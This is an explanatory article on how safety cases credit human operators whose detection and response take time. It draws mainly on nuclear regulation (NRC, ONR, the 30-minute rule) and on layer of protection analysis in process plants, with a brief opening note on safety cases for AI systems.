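# How Safety Cases Credit Human Oversight When Detection and Response Take Time

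## What does it mean to credit a person with preventing an accident?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings, and since about 2024 researchers and AI developers have been working out how to write them for AI systems. Many of these arguments depend on a person, such as an operator who answers an alarm, a driver who takes back the wheel, or a reviewer who reads a flagged exchange and shuts an AI agent down. That person prevents an accident only if the correction takes effect before the harm happens. Anyone who relies on the person therefore has to show that the person is fast enough as well as competent.

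Safety cases come from Britain, where the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system, such as that a heated chemical vessel will not burst if its cooling fails. The evidence might be alarm tests, timed drills and a calculation of how fast the vessel heats up. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework for AI that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. It is easy to make the same omission when the safeguard is a person. Fast drill times support the claim that someone will respond quickly in an emergency only with an argument that the drills resembled the emergency.

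*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to advanced AI. In its scheme, a developer starts from the claim that its systems will not cause a catastrophe and splits it into narrower claims, such as that the model's weights will not leave the server. The developer then lays these out in goal structuring notation, a flow chart that links claims to the reasons for them. The developer may also assign a probability to each box and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. The system includes people, such as contractors who review flagged outputs, so a developer who uses probabilities must also estimate how reliable the reviewers are.

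### Credit

Credit is the risk reduction that may be claimed for a safeguard or a human action in a safety case. A person's presence alone earns no credit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had to remind plant owners of this in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), which describes plants that, without good enough grounds, had counted on operators to do the job of automatic equipment or had changed the response times they assumed.

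Salem Unit 2 is the most instructive case because the plant had operators and written instructions but lacked evidence that the operators could finish in time. After a small leak in the reactor's cooling circuit, the crew has to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to long-term recirculation. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, which gave operators less time, and assumed that they would have 11.3 minutes for the whole switchover. NRC inspectors asked what supported that figure in the worst case, where a particular valve fails to close automatically. The plant's training simulator could not reproduce the failure, the crew trials had left out the extra steps the failure would require, and the analysis had ignored credible operator errors.

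When the NRC reviews such a proposal, it looks at the exact actions, the conditions in which people would perform them, the route they would walk, the procedure, the training, and any extra staff or equipment. It also asks which instruments would show that the action is necessary and that it has worked, how long it would take to recover from a mistake, and how much the action affects risk. The effect on risk can decide the outcome. At another plant, the owner had added manual steps to a system for taking samples after an accident, and the NRC did not require prior approval, partly because a sampling error would have had a negligible effect on the accident's consequences.

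An action can also be welcome even when a safety case cannot take credit for it. Earlier NRC guidance, quoted in the notice, allows operators to put a plant into a safe condition by hand, with the restriction that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". The operator should still act, but the plant's owner cannot cite that action as a reason to do without the automatic system.

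### The timeline of a fault

Some time after a fault begins (onset), a sensor or a person picks up a sign of it (detection), and a signal reaches whoever has to respond (alert). That person works out what has gone wrong (diagnosis), chooses a response (decision) and carries it out (action). The action then needs time to take effect. Opening a valve, for example, may not cool anything for several minutes. The last useful moment is the latest point at which the effect can still prevent the harm.

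The detection delay runs from the onset to the alert, and the response delay runs from the alert to the moment the action takes effect. The time required is the sum of the two delays. The time available runs from the onset to the last useful moment, and the margin is the time available minus the time required. Prevention means stopping the harmful event within the time available, while mitigation means limiting its consequences once it has begun. Whether a late response deserves credit for mitigation is a separate dispute.

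Engineers do not all measure the time available for an operator's response from the same point. In January 2008, a reviewer commenting on a draft about crediting manual actions, which the NRC has posted with the comments attached, asked about one of its limits, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The reviewer wanted to know whether the draft meant from the start of the event or from its detection. If a vessel bursts 20 minutes after its cooling fails, and the alarm takes 15 minutes to sound, the operator has 5 minutes to act. Someone who counts the 20 minutes from the alarm could credit an action that comes as much as 15 minutes after the vessel bursts.

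NRC documents differ on when available time starts. The NRC's guidance on what reactor staff can do by hand during a fire, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), starts it at the cue for action. In IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method for estimating the chance of human error, the NRC calls the whole span from the start of the event the "system time window" and subtracts the delay before operators acknowledge the cue to get the "time available". Either convention works as long as available and required time are measured from the same starting point. Measuring from the start of the event has the advantage of counting slow detection as time spent.

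### The timing condition

An action can earn credit for prevention only if

time required + allowance for uncertainty ≤ time available.

The margin has to be at least as large as the allowance. For example, suppose a heated vessel ruptures 20 minutes after its cooling fails. Detection takes 2 minutes, the operator needs 8 minutes to diagnose the problem and start the backup cooling, and the cooling then takes 5 minutes to work. The table gives the minutes since the cooling failed, first for that operator and then for one who takes twice as long.

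| Event | Operator takes 8 minutes | Operator takes 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm reaches the operator | 2 | 2 |
| Backup cooling starts | 10 | 18 |
| Backup cooling takes effect | 15 | 23 |
| Vessel ruptures if still uncooled | 20 | 20 |
| Margin | 5 | −3 |

The first operator has a margin of 5 minutes, and the action can earn credit if that covers the uncertainty in the other figures. The second operator's action earns no credit because, although he diagnoses the fault correctly, the backup cooling starts working 3 minutes after the vessel bursts.

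The time allowance should be large enough to make an action reliable, and the NRC distinguishes reliable actions from feasible ones. A crew that succeeds once in three tries has shown that the action is feasible. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varied conditions. The allowance is needed because a demonstration is nearly always easier than a real emergency. In a real fire, an operator may have to get through a locked door, turn a stiff handwheel, wear breathing apparatus, step past charged hoses and shout over the noise. The fire may also damage equipment sooner than the analysts expected, leaving less time to act.

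The guidance closes some obvious loopholes. Plant staff should pick the crew for a demonstration at random, without limiting the choice to crews fresh from training, and should not lay out the tools beforehand. They should not rely on an action until a crew has demonstrated it. An action should generally get no credit if smoke could significantly affect visibility.

Doubling the operator's time, as in the table, is close to what specialists once recommended. In 2004 the NRC convened an expert panel to estimate how much extra time would cover the uncertainties that a demonstration leaves out. The panel's work pointed to a factor of 2. If the crew needs 15 minutes in the demonstration, the plant should still be safe if the crew needs 30. The vessel would fail that test because the operator and the backup cooling need 13 minutes after the alarm, which doubles to 26, and only 18 minutes remain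 before the rupture. The NRC later dropped the rule for which it had convened the panel, and it presents the factor of 2 as an illustration that analysts need not follow. Even so, the vessel's margin of 5 minutes on a 15-minute response looks thin by comparison.

A standards body can also fix the minimum times in advance. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard on operator response times, lists the shortest intervals that a reactor's design must provide "to permit credit for safety-related operator actions" (quoted from GlobalSpec's excerpt of an older edition). Competent operators should need less time than this, and ANSI/ANS-58.8 warns against using the intervals to estimate how long people actually take.

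The estimate of the time available needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of the time required. For a reactor, engineers can calculate the time available from physics. *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) does this with a computer code that simulates the flow of water and heat through the plant. But the result depends on the assumptions, and it can be tempting to choose ones that give the operator enough time. At Prairie Island, another of the cases in the 1997 notice, a test in 1995 showed that an emergency water intake could not deliver its design flow. The owner proposed that operators would shut off nonessential uses of cooling water after an earthquake. To give them time to do it, the owner assumed that a canal with no earthquake-resistant design would remain usable for at least an hour after the earthquake. The NRC took enforcement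 action.

### The probabilistic form

The timing condition gives a yes or a no. Analysts who need a number can break the chance of success into three terms:

P(success) = P(detection) × P(response finishes in time, given detection) × P(action works, given a timely response).

The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA groups the terms differently. It calculates the probability of human failure as P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t). P_c is the chance that people fail to detect, understand, decide, act or coordinate correctly even though they have enough time, and P_t is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. In the chance of success, (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t), the first factor therefore covers human failures of both detection and action, and the second covers timing. Equipment failures that people didn't cause need a separate term. The NRC treats the time required and the time available as uncertain, each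 with its own probability distribution. If the time available is a fixed deadline, P_t is the share of responses that take longer than the deadline.

An average response time is not enough to calculate that share. In the vessel example, the operator has 13 minutes from the alarm to start the backup cooling (20 minutes, less 2 for detection and 5 for the cooling to take effect). Suppose one team always takes 8 minutes, while another takes 4 minutes four times out of five and 24 minutes the fifth time. Both teams average 8 minutes, but the second loses the vessel one time in five, while the first never does.

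Real response times can look like the second team's. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) summarises analyses of how long reactor crews took to respond in simulator experiments. A lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, generally fitted the data better than the alternatives. In one set of experiments, the 95th percentile could reach six times the median. Chang suggests a factor of two as a reasonable bound for actions that take a long time, but control-room actions of less than about 20 minutes showed large uncertainty.

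Those factors make a big difference to the vessel. Suppose the operator's response time is lognormally distributed with a median of 8 minutes. If the 95th percentile is twice the median, about one response in eight misses the 13-minute deadline. If it is six times the median, about one in three does. If the alarm also detects 99% of cooling failures and the backup cooling works 98% of the time, the overall chance of success is about 85% with the narrow spread and 65% with the wide one. The median response time is the same in both cases, and most of the failures come from operators responding too late.

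There are reasons not to rely too heavily on such figures. The simulator data include crews who made a mistake and then recovered, whereas IDHEAS-ECA defines the time required as the time taken without such mistakes. An analyst who uses the raw spread may therefore count some errors twice, once in P_c and once in P_t. Chang also reports little data on tasks outside the control room and little information about how uncertain the time available is. Operators can change the time available, for example by adjusting a flow of water. Chang recommends that conventional analyses treat it as a fixed value until better guidance exists. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes guidance for estimating both distributions, which draws partly on expert judgement because the data are limited.

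An automatic system responds to a sensor's signal by a fixed rule, but a person must first diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and a slow crew can lose most of its time in those two steps. ANSI/ANS-58.8 therefore sets requirements, according to GlobalSpec's summary, for determining which actions designers may leave to an operator and which they must automate or eliminate by design. As a rough rule, nuclear practice relies on automatic systems for about the first 30 minutes of an accident.

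## Why do nuclear safety cases leave the first 30 minutes to automatic systems?

Reactor operators are most likely to make a mistake just after something has gone wrong, when they are stressed, face many alarms and do not yet know what has happened. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects automatic systems to keep a plant safe without human help for about the first half hour. It explains this in a guide for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024).

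The rule comes from two principles that ONR's inspectors use to judge safety cases. ESS.8 covers fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. For these faults, safety systems should start automatically and do their job without needing anyone to intervene. ESS.9 covers safety systems that need human support later. The plant's owner has to show that such a system can run unaided for long enough, and ONR's supporting text sets the minimum at approximately 30 minutes. A plant might meet this requirement through its equipment, for example by holding enough cooling water that nobody needs to start anything by hand early on.

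ONR says that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and that such an analysis would give a different answer for each event and each plant. Its reason is that people make fewer errors once they have had time to think, which supports having a waiting period but doesn't favour 30 minutes over 20 or 40. The figure is still useful because designers have to choose the size of pumps and tanks before anyone can time a crew. As the design matures, the owner has to test the early assumptions, and may have to change the design if those assumptions were not cautious enough.

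The safety case shouldn't depend on anything operators do in the first 30 minutes, but they are free to act. They may start a safety system before the automatic signal arrives, or try to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is working correctly while the protection signal still requires it. An owner may want operators to step in early for commercial reasons, and ONR accepts this if the action cannot defeat a working safety system.

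### The timeline from T0 to T4

ONR sets out the timeline of a fault as seven points. Suppose the operators have to start a cooling system by hand. An alarm reaches them after 1 minute, they spend 11 minutes working out what to do, and the action takes 6 minutes. The system then takes 20 minutes to make the plant safe. The table gives the timeline in minutes for a slow fault and a faster one.

| Point | Meaning | Slow fault | Faster fault |
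|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | An alarm tells the operators | 1 | 1 |
| Tp | The operators have a diagnosis and are ready to act | 12 | 12 |
| T2 | The safety case may start to count their action | 31 | 31 |
| Tc | The operators finish the action, if they start at T2 | 37 | 37 |
| T3 | Last useful moment for the safety system to start | 45 | 28 |
| T4 | The plant is safe, if the system starts at T3 | 65 | 48 |

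In the slow fault, the operators are ready at minute 12, but the safety case has to assume that they wait until minute 31, 30 minutes after the alarm. On that assumption, they finish at minute 37, 8 minutes before T3, so the safety case can credit their action. T3 is the latest time the cooling can start, so it already allows for the 20 minutes that the cooling system needs. The rupture time in the vessel example was instead the time by which the cooling had to have taken effect.

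The safety case for the slow fault allows for a long delay in diagnosis. If the operators take 19 minutes longer than expected to diagnose the fault, they are ready at minute 31 and the rest of the schedule doesn't change. ONR treats this gap between Tp and T2 as a margin, and its inspectors ask whether it is large enough to cover the uncertainty in the estimate. Any further delay reduces the 8 minutes before T3. If the analysis shows that the operators need more than 30 minutes to get ready, T2 is set later, at Tp. The 30 minutes are therefore a minimum, and an owner can't assume 30 minutes for a diagnosis that takes 40.

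In the faster fault, the safety case can't credit the operators' action. They could start at minute 12 and finish at minute 18, which is 10 minutes before the deadline, but nothing they do before minute 31 counts. The owner has to automate the cooling or give the plant more time, for instance with a larger store of water that delays T3 by more than 9 minutes.

Leaving out operators who would probably succeed can be justified because their failure rate may still be high. To meet the deadline at minute 28, the operators have to be ready within 21 minutes of the alarm. Suppose their median time is 11 minutes and their times follow the lognormal distribution that Chang found in simulator data. If the 95th percentile is twice the median, about 6% of crews would be late. If it is six times the median, about 28% would be. A plant can also satisfy the 30-minute rule and still have unreliable operators.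 In the slow fault, they have 38 minutes to get ready, and with the same two spreads, between 0.2% and 13% of crews would be late. ONR warns its inspectors that the time available is never the only influence on how well operators perform and may not be the main one. The owner also has to justify the task, the displays, the procedures and the training.

ONR expects estimates of how long operators need to include an orientation period, when they finish what they were doing and make sense of the alarms. It also recommends checking whether a small, foreseeable delay could suddenly make the outcome much worse. The 30 minutes apply only once, to the initial diagnosis. When new information arrives later in the accident, the owner must show there is enough time for the next task but need not add another 30 minutes.

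### When the 30 minutes start

European regulators disagree about when to start counting the minutes. In its supporting text, ONR counts from the moment the safety system starts up, but in its guide it tells analysts who model the operators' response to count from the alarm. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), whose rules ONR regards as good practice, counts from the initiating event. WENRA expects that operators will not have to start safety systems within 30 minutes of that event and requires owners to justify any earlier action that the design needs.

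With an alarm at minute 1, the two rules differ by one minute. But if the alarm in the slow fault takes 10 minutes, the difference matters. Under WENRA's rule, the safety case can count on the operators from minute 30, and they finish at minute 36. Under ONR's rule, it can count on them only from minute 40, so they finish at minute 46, one minute after the deadline, T3. ONR's rule is stricter here because its 30 minutes start at the alarm, so that a slow alarm doesn't reduce the operators' time to think, while T3 is still measured from the start of the fault.

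In its guidance on safety analysis, which ONR quotes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says the minimum time before analysts credit operators may be, for example, 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant. The IAEA expects owners to justify the figure for their own reactor.

ONR accepts 60 minutes as a possible starting point early in a design, but it has not adopted the figure and warns that it may be too short. If the control room sends someone to do the work, the analysis should allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, then add time for communication, travel and the action itself. Suppose it takes 3 minutes to pass on the instruction, 12 to reach the valves and 20 to turn them. With 30 minutes for diagnosis, the total is 65 minutes, so a safety case based on 60 would credit the action 5 minutes too early.

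### Exceptions

A safety case may credit a crane driver with stopping a load in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control of the crane, few faults are possible, and the right response to all of them is to stop. ONR allows owners to make similar arguments for other workers who get a clear signal, have little to decide and can see at once whether the action has worked. The 30 minutes exist mainly to give people time to diagnose the fault, so they matter less when there is little to diagnose. On a nuclear site's chemical plant, workers may only need to evacuate to be protected, and the owner can claim less than 30 minutes for this if analysis supports it.

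Existing plants can also depart from the rule, because it may not be practicable to rebuild them. ONR considers each case separately. The owner has to show why it is not reasonably practicable to automate the action, and leave a margin for uncertainty after allowing for the operators' other tasks. The alarm should be unmistakable, and the action should be simple and set out in written instructions. ONR wants training to concentrate on the decision to act, because operators may hesitate over an action they almost never take and that could cost the company a lot of money.

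The 30 minutes do not apply to probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely accidents are. For that analysis, ONR asks for a best estimate of the operators' timing. In the faster fault, the analysis that tests the plant's design gives the operators no credit, while the probabilistic analysis may assume that they finish at around minute 18 and assign a probability that they fail. Both can appear in the same safety case without contradiction, because the first tests whether the plant is safe without early help from the operators and the second estimates what would probably happen.

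The 30-minute rule does not apply to severe accidents either, which go beyond the faults a plant's design has to withstand. An owner may claim that operators would act early to limit the damage, and the analysis can again use best estimates. But operators have experienced such accidents only in emergency exercises and perhaps in simulators, which model them only to a limited extent. The stress and uncertainty would also be greater than in an ordinary fault. ONR therefore tells its inspectors to treat claims of early action with considerable caution. An owner that cannot support a claim should change the plant or how it runs the plant so that the safety case no longer needs the claim in that form.

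### The American time tests

American engineers started with a shorter period and had no better evidence for it. *Safety Related Operator Action*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report by Bott and Haas, describes a "ten-minute rule" that designers and regulators often used in the 1970s, although nobody had written it down or given a basis for it. In 1973, an American Nuclear Society (ANS) working group wrote a first draft of a standard based on the same ten minutes. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, voted against the draft in 1974. The commission wanted more automation and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour.

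The 1976 draft set the margin by type of event. It gave operators 10 minutes for the more frequent, less severe events and 20 minutes for the two rarer, more serious classes. The reasoning was that rare, severe events are more stressful and less familiar, so people need longer. The working group recognised that it did not have the data to justify these values, but it released them because regulators were settling the question plant by plant and designers needed consistent values.

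This draft became the standard that is now ANSI/ANS-58.8. To find how much time the operators had, a designer worked out when the plant would exceed a design limit, then subtracted the time before the first alarm and the time the equipment would need to work. The result had to pass two tests. The first reserved the opening 10 or 20 minutes for automatic systems. The second required a minimum time for the action, which in one version of the draft included at least 45 seconds for each switch or valve that the operator had to move. With a 20-minute margin and four valves, for example, the operators needed at least 23 minutes after the alarm. If they had less, the designer had to automate the action or change the plant.

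Researchers soon tested the reasoning behind the margins. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) found that 24 groups of operators in a simulator generally responded within the draft's times, but that their response times did not correspond to the severity of the event. In *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the final report of the same research programme, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues considered it inadequate to treat reliability as a function of time alone, because "sufficient time alone will not guarantee reliable operation". Their alternative was a computer model that estimated the probability distribution of the time operators needed to complete a task correctly.

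The first published edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), nevertheless kept the time tests, which a design had to pass before its safety analysis could take credit for an operator. It also allowed operators to perform a safety action only if one mistake in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements, so an action could pass both time tests and still earn no credit. The NRC later quoted this condition to plant owners.

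### Issue B-17

The NRC tried to settle how much American plants should automate. In 1978 it identified the question as an unresolved issue, B-17, and in March 1982 it estimated what an answer would be worth. The NRC's *Item B-17* gives the failure rates it assumed:

| Who or what acts | Assumed failures per demand |
|---|---|
| Trained operators, in the stressful early period | 0.01 |
| Trained operators, later | 0.001 |
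| Automatic controls | 0.0001 |

On these figures, automation makes an early action 100 times less likely to fail and a later one 10 times less likely. This puts the reasoning behind the 30-minute rule into numbers, although the NRC only assumed the failure rates for a rough calculation.

The NRC estimated the total risk from American reactors over their remaining lives at 280,000 man-rem, a measure of the radiation dose to the whole population. It attributed 40% of this to operator error and divided that share equally between the early and late periods, or 56,000 man-rem each. It assumed that operators carried out 10% of early emergency actions and 50% of later ones, and that new rules would automate half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones. The estimated benefit was 2,800 man-rem from the early period and about 5,000 from the later one. The later benefit was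 larger, even though automation improves early actions far more, because operators had so few early actions left to automate.

The NRC's estimate of a 7,800 man-rem benefit may be too low. The 56,000 man-rem for the early period is already the risk from operator error. If that risk comes mainly from the actions operators perform, automating half of them should remove about half of it, but the NRC assumed a reduction of only a twentieth. Without the extra reduction for the operators' share of the work, the total benefit would be about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times the NRC's estimate. The NRC called the uncertainties very large and said that a more specific analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It estimated the cost at $72 million and gave the issue medium priority.

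The NRC hoped to use ANSI/ANS-58.8 to close issue B-17. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* (1991), a conference paper, reported that the standard's working group was checking the 1984 time tests against newer industry data and that the NRC was taking a great interest. The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), aimed for intervals within the range of "empirically valid response times". In 1995 the NRC's staff proposed to endorse it and close B-17, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which reviews safety questions for the NRC, advised against this, objecting that the standard's technical basis was not available for review.

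The staff then gave up on closing the issue with a time criterion. In 2000 it proposed closing B-17 without new requirements, and the ACRS agreed in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The staff argued that plants had dealt with the concern since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 through better training, plant-specific simulators and risk studies, and new emergency procedures. It added that further automation would neither be cost-effective nor substantially improve safety.

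The new procedures are the part of this argument most relevant to time, because they tell operators how to respond to symptoms, such as a falling water level, before anyone has identified the cause. Kozinsky and colleagues explain that operators can then stop diagnosing once they have confirmed the disturbance and classified its symptoms. This should make early human action faster, but it does not show that people are as reliable as the NRC assumes automatic controls to be.

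### From fixed times to demonstrated times

The same question arose with fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of both the main safety equipment and its backup. The NRC responded in 1980 with rules for keeping the two apart. Where both sets of cables ran through the same area, a plant could separate them with a three-hour fire barrier, or with either a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space if it also installed fire detectors and automatic suppression.

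In the early 1990s it emerged that Thermo-Lag, a widely used barrier material, would not last for the required time. Instead of replacing it, some plants relied on operators to go out during a fire and work the equipment by hand. The NRC had not approved this, and in 2002 it told the industry that the practice broke the rules. In *Fire Protection Program* (2005), it proposed adding conditions for such actions to its regulations, but it dropped the proposal after concluding that the change would not significantly reduce the number of plants asking for exemptions. It kept the conditions as guidance for judging those requests.

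The NRC guidance asks for timed demonstrations with enough time to spare for a crew to make a mistake and correct it. It does not reserve a fixed period for automatic systems. The NRC also separates preventive actions from reactive ones. Operators take a preventive action as soon as they know where the fire is, without waiting to see what it damages. They take a reactive action only after something has gone wrong and they have diagnosed it. A plant that is short of time can therefore gain some by making an action preventive.

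American plants also take credit for control-room actions well inside 30 minutes. An industry draft, which the NRC (2008) posted with reviewers' comments, gives examples from approved safety analyses, including shutting down the main coolant pumps or starting emergency feedwater in less than 15 minutes. If the emergency cooling starts by mistake while the reactor is running, operators may have less than 10 minutes to respond.

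The paper proposed going further when a failure of the digital control system coincides with an accident. It argued that two separate alarms would send operators straight to the emergency procedures, with hardly any time lost to diagnosis. For one type of design, it proposed allowing only one minute for diagnosis, the time it assumed for a single manipulation. The NRC's staff replied that instant diagnosis did not seem realistic, because such a failure would set off a cascade of alarms and slow the operators down. ONR gives the same reason for leaving the first 30 minutes to automatic systems.

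The current edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), is also closer to the approach in the fire guidance. Earlier editions set minimum times, while this one covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for "time-limited manual actions". The ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024. Tracking matters because a crew may no longer be able to match a time it once achieved after the plant changes its procedures, equipment or staff.

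## How much credit does a process plant get for an operator who answers an alarm?

Chemical plants, refineries and fuel terminals usually credit an operator who answers an alarm with cutting the risk of an accident by a factor of ten. Some companies allow no credit, and a few allow a factor of 100. Engineers at these plants estimate how often each safeguard fails and multiply the results, counting the operator as one of the safeguards if there is enough time to act. Process plants have no general waiting period like the nuclear industry's 30 minutes.

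### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers work out the credit for an operator's response with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed with Dow and other companies in the 1990s. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, sets out the steps. The analyst picks one accident, such as a burst vessel, and estimates the frequency of an initiating event, which would cause the accident if nothing intervened. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each independent protection layer, a safeguard that works regardless of the initiating event and of the other layers. The multiplication also includes layers that only limit the consequences. If the result is above the company's target, the plant needs another layer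 or a better one.

Suppose the cooling of a heated vessel fails once every ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. The number of times the vessel bursts per year is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 years. If the response takes longer than the process allows, the operator's factor becomes 1, and the result is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 years. If the company's target is 0.0001, it now has to find another factor of ten, for example from an automatic shutdown.

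The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the control system that regulates the cooling also sounds the alarm, and that it breaks down once every 50 years. The operator then gets no alarm, so the operator's probability of failure is 1, and the vessel bursts 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year from this cause. The breakdown happens a fifth as often as an ordinary cooling failure but adds twice as much risk. Together, the two causes give 0.0003 bursts a year, three times the figure for ordinary cooling failures alone. Chambers, who works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and has reviewed LOPA studies for about 20 years, typically sees three to five credible causes for an accident. He warns that analysts who consider them one at a time can end up with too little protection.

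### Process safety time

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, defines process safety time as the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety system does not act. The operator always has less time than this to respond. Suppose a vessel bursts 40 minutes after its cooling fails, and the operator has to go out and open a valve by hand.

| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since the cooling failed |
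|---|---|---|
| Temperature rises to the alarm setting | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor registers it and the alarm sounds | 1 | 11 |
| Operator notices the alarm and decides what to do | 10 | 21 |
| Operator walks to the valve and opens it | 6 | 27 |
| Backup cooling takes effect | 5 | 32 |
| Vessel bursts if still uncooled | – | 40 |

The margin is 8 minutes. Sensors and powered valves usually take up little of the time. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, gives a delay of 5 to 40 seconds for a thermowell, the tube that protects a temperature sensor. It gives 0.5 to 2 seconds per inch for a shutdown valve, so a 12-inch valve closes in 6 to 24 seconds. Hand-operated valves can be much slower. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) warns that some take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a valve wrench.

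The alarm setting matters more. If the temperature took 20 minutes to reach it instead of 10, the backup cooling would take effect at minute 42, and the operator would lose all credit. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time between the alarm and the hazard as

(hazardous value − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change.

They call this the process safety time, but the definition in IEC 61511 also includes the time before the alarm. In the vessel example, their formula would give 30 minutes instead of 40.

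Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a design for a para-xylene plant. In one simulated fault, a compressor that normally discharges gas at 62°C loses its upstream refrigeration. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by, say, 4°C a minute, the operator would have 10 minutes to respond before it reached the limit. Lowering the alarm to 70°C would give 12.5 minutes. Even an alarm set at the normal temperature, which would sound constantly, would give only 14.5 minutes, so no alarm setting could give the operator 20.

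Akintoye and Harrow count an alarm as a protection layer only if the operator has at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond, a minimum they take from EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarm systems. In all three faults they describe, the operators would have had far less time, so none of the alarms could count.

Other guidance allows shorter responses. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) want operators to have more than 10 minutes to respond if they have to go into the plant and more than 5 if they can do everything from the control room. They also want the response time limit to be at most half the process safety time. A 10-minute limit therefore requires a process safety time of at least 20 minutes, which narrows the gap between the two sets of guidance. *Time to Consequence Simulation in LNG Facility*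 attributes the same rule to the American version of IEC 61511, which applies it to automatic systems because estimates of process safety time are uncertain.

The vessel fails this test because the response takes 22 minutes from the alarm setting to the moment the cooling works, 2 minutes more than half of 40. But Bridges and colleagues also define the limit as the whole time from the alarm setting to the point of no return. The operator then has 30 minutes and passes, but without the margin that the halving was meant to provide.

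According to *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis*, analysts often defer or overlook this estimate. An operator's factor of 0.1 may then stay in the analysis even though nobody has checked whether it should be 1.

### Conditions for credit

An operator who is fast enough must also be independent of whatever caused the fault. In Chambers's example of a fuel terminal, one automatic gauge shows the control room when to stop filling a tank and also triggers the high-level alarm. If the gauge sticks, the operator sees no reason to stop and hears no alarm. Akintoye and Harrow recount how, at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a failed level sensor kept the alarm from sounding and a separate switch failed to shut off the flow. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded. An alarm that depends on the gauge deserves no credit against a stuck gauge, but it may still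 deserve credit if a ship delivers too much fuel.

People can share causes of failure as well. Bridges and colleagues do not credit an operator with correcting his own mistake, because the tiredness, distraction or bad instructions that caused it may still be there when the alarm sounds. Bridges and Clark extend this to the operator's whole workgroup, including supervisors, and often to maintenance staff too, because people who trust each other check each other poorly. They normally make an exception if the second response happens in a different place or much later, or if the alarm keeps repeating.

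This can change the result by a factor of ten. Chambers assumes that the terminal's staff line up the wrong tank once in 200 transfers. With 50 transfers a year, that is 0.25 potential overfills a year. If a colleague who answers the alarm counts as independent, the figure drops to 0.025. If not, it stays at 0.25. (Chambers offers these numbers only as an illustration, and neither he nor HSE endorses them for other plants.)

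The plant must also decide in advance what the operator should do. For alarms with a safety role, HSE cites EEMUA 191, which calls for a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". The alarm should look different from the others, have the highest priority and stay in view while it is active. The plant should also verify that the operator's workload allows the claimed performance. Bridges and colleagues rule out credit for responding to any fault that is new to the operator and needs diagnosis.

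Everyone who might have to answer the alarm needs training, including those who cover for illness and holidays. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, points out that operators often have no time to look up a procedure once the alarm sounds, so they have to practise until the response is second nature. The plant also has to test the response periodically and audit the tests.

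### Credit limits

HSE divides alarms that help to prevent major accidents into two classes. *HSE's Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* places an alarm in the lower class if the plant claims that it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. These alarms need more documentation, training and testing than ordinary ones. If the plant claims a factor above 10, the alarm becomes a safety instrumented system, and IEC 61511 applies to the whole chain, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses.

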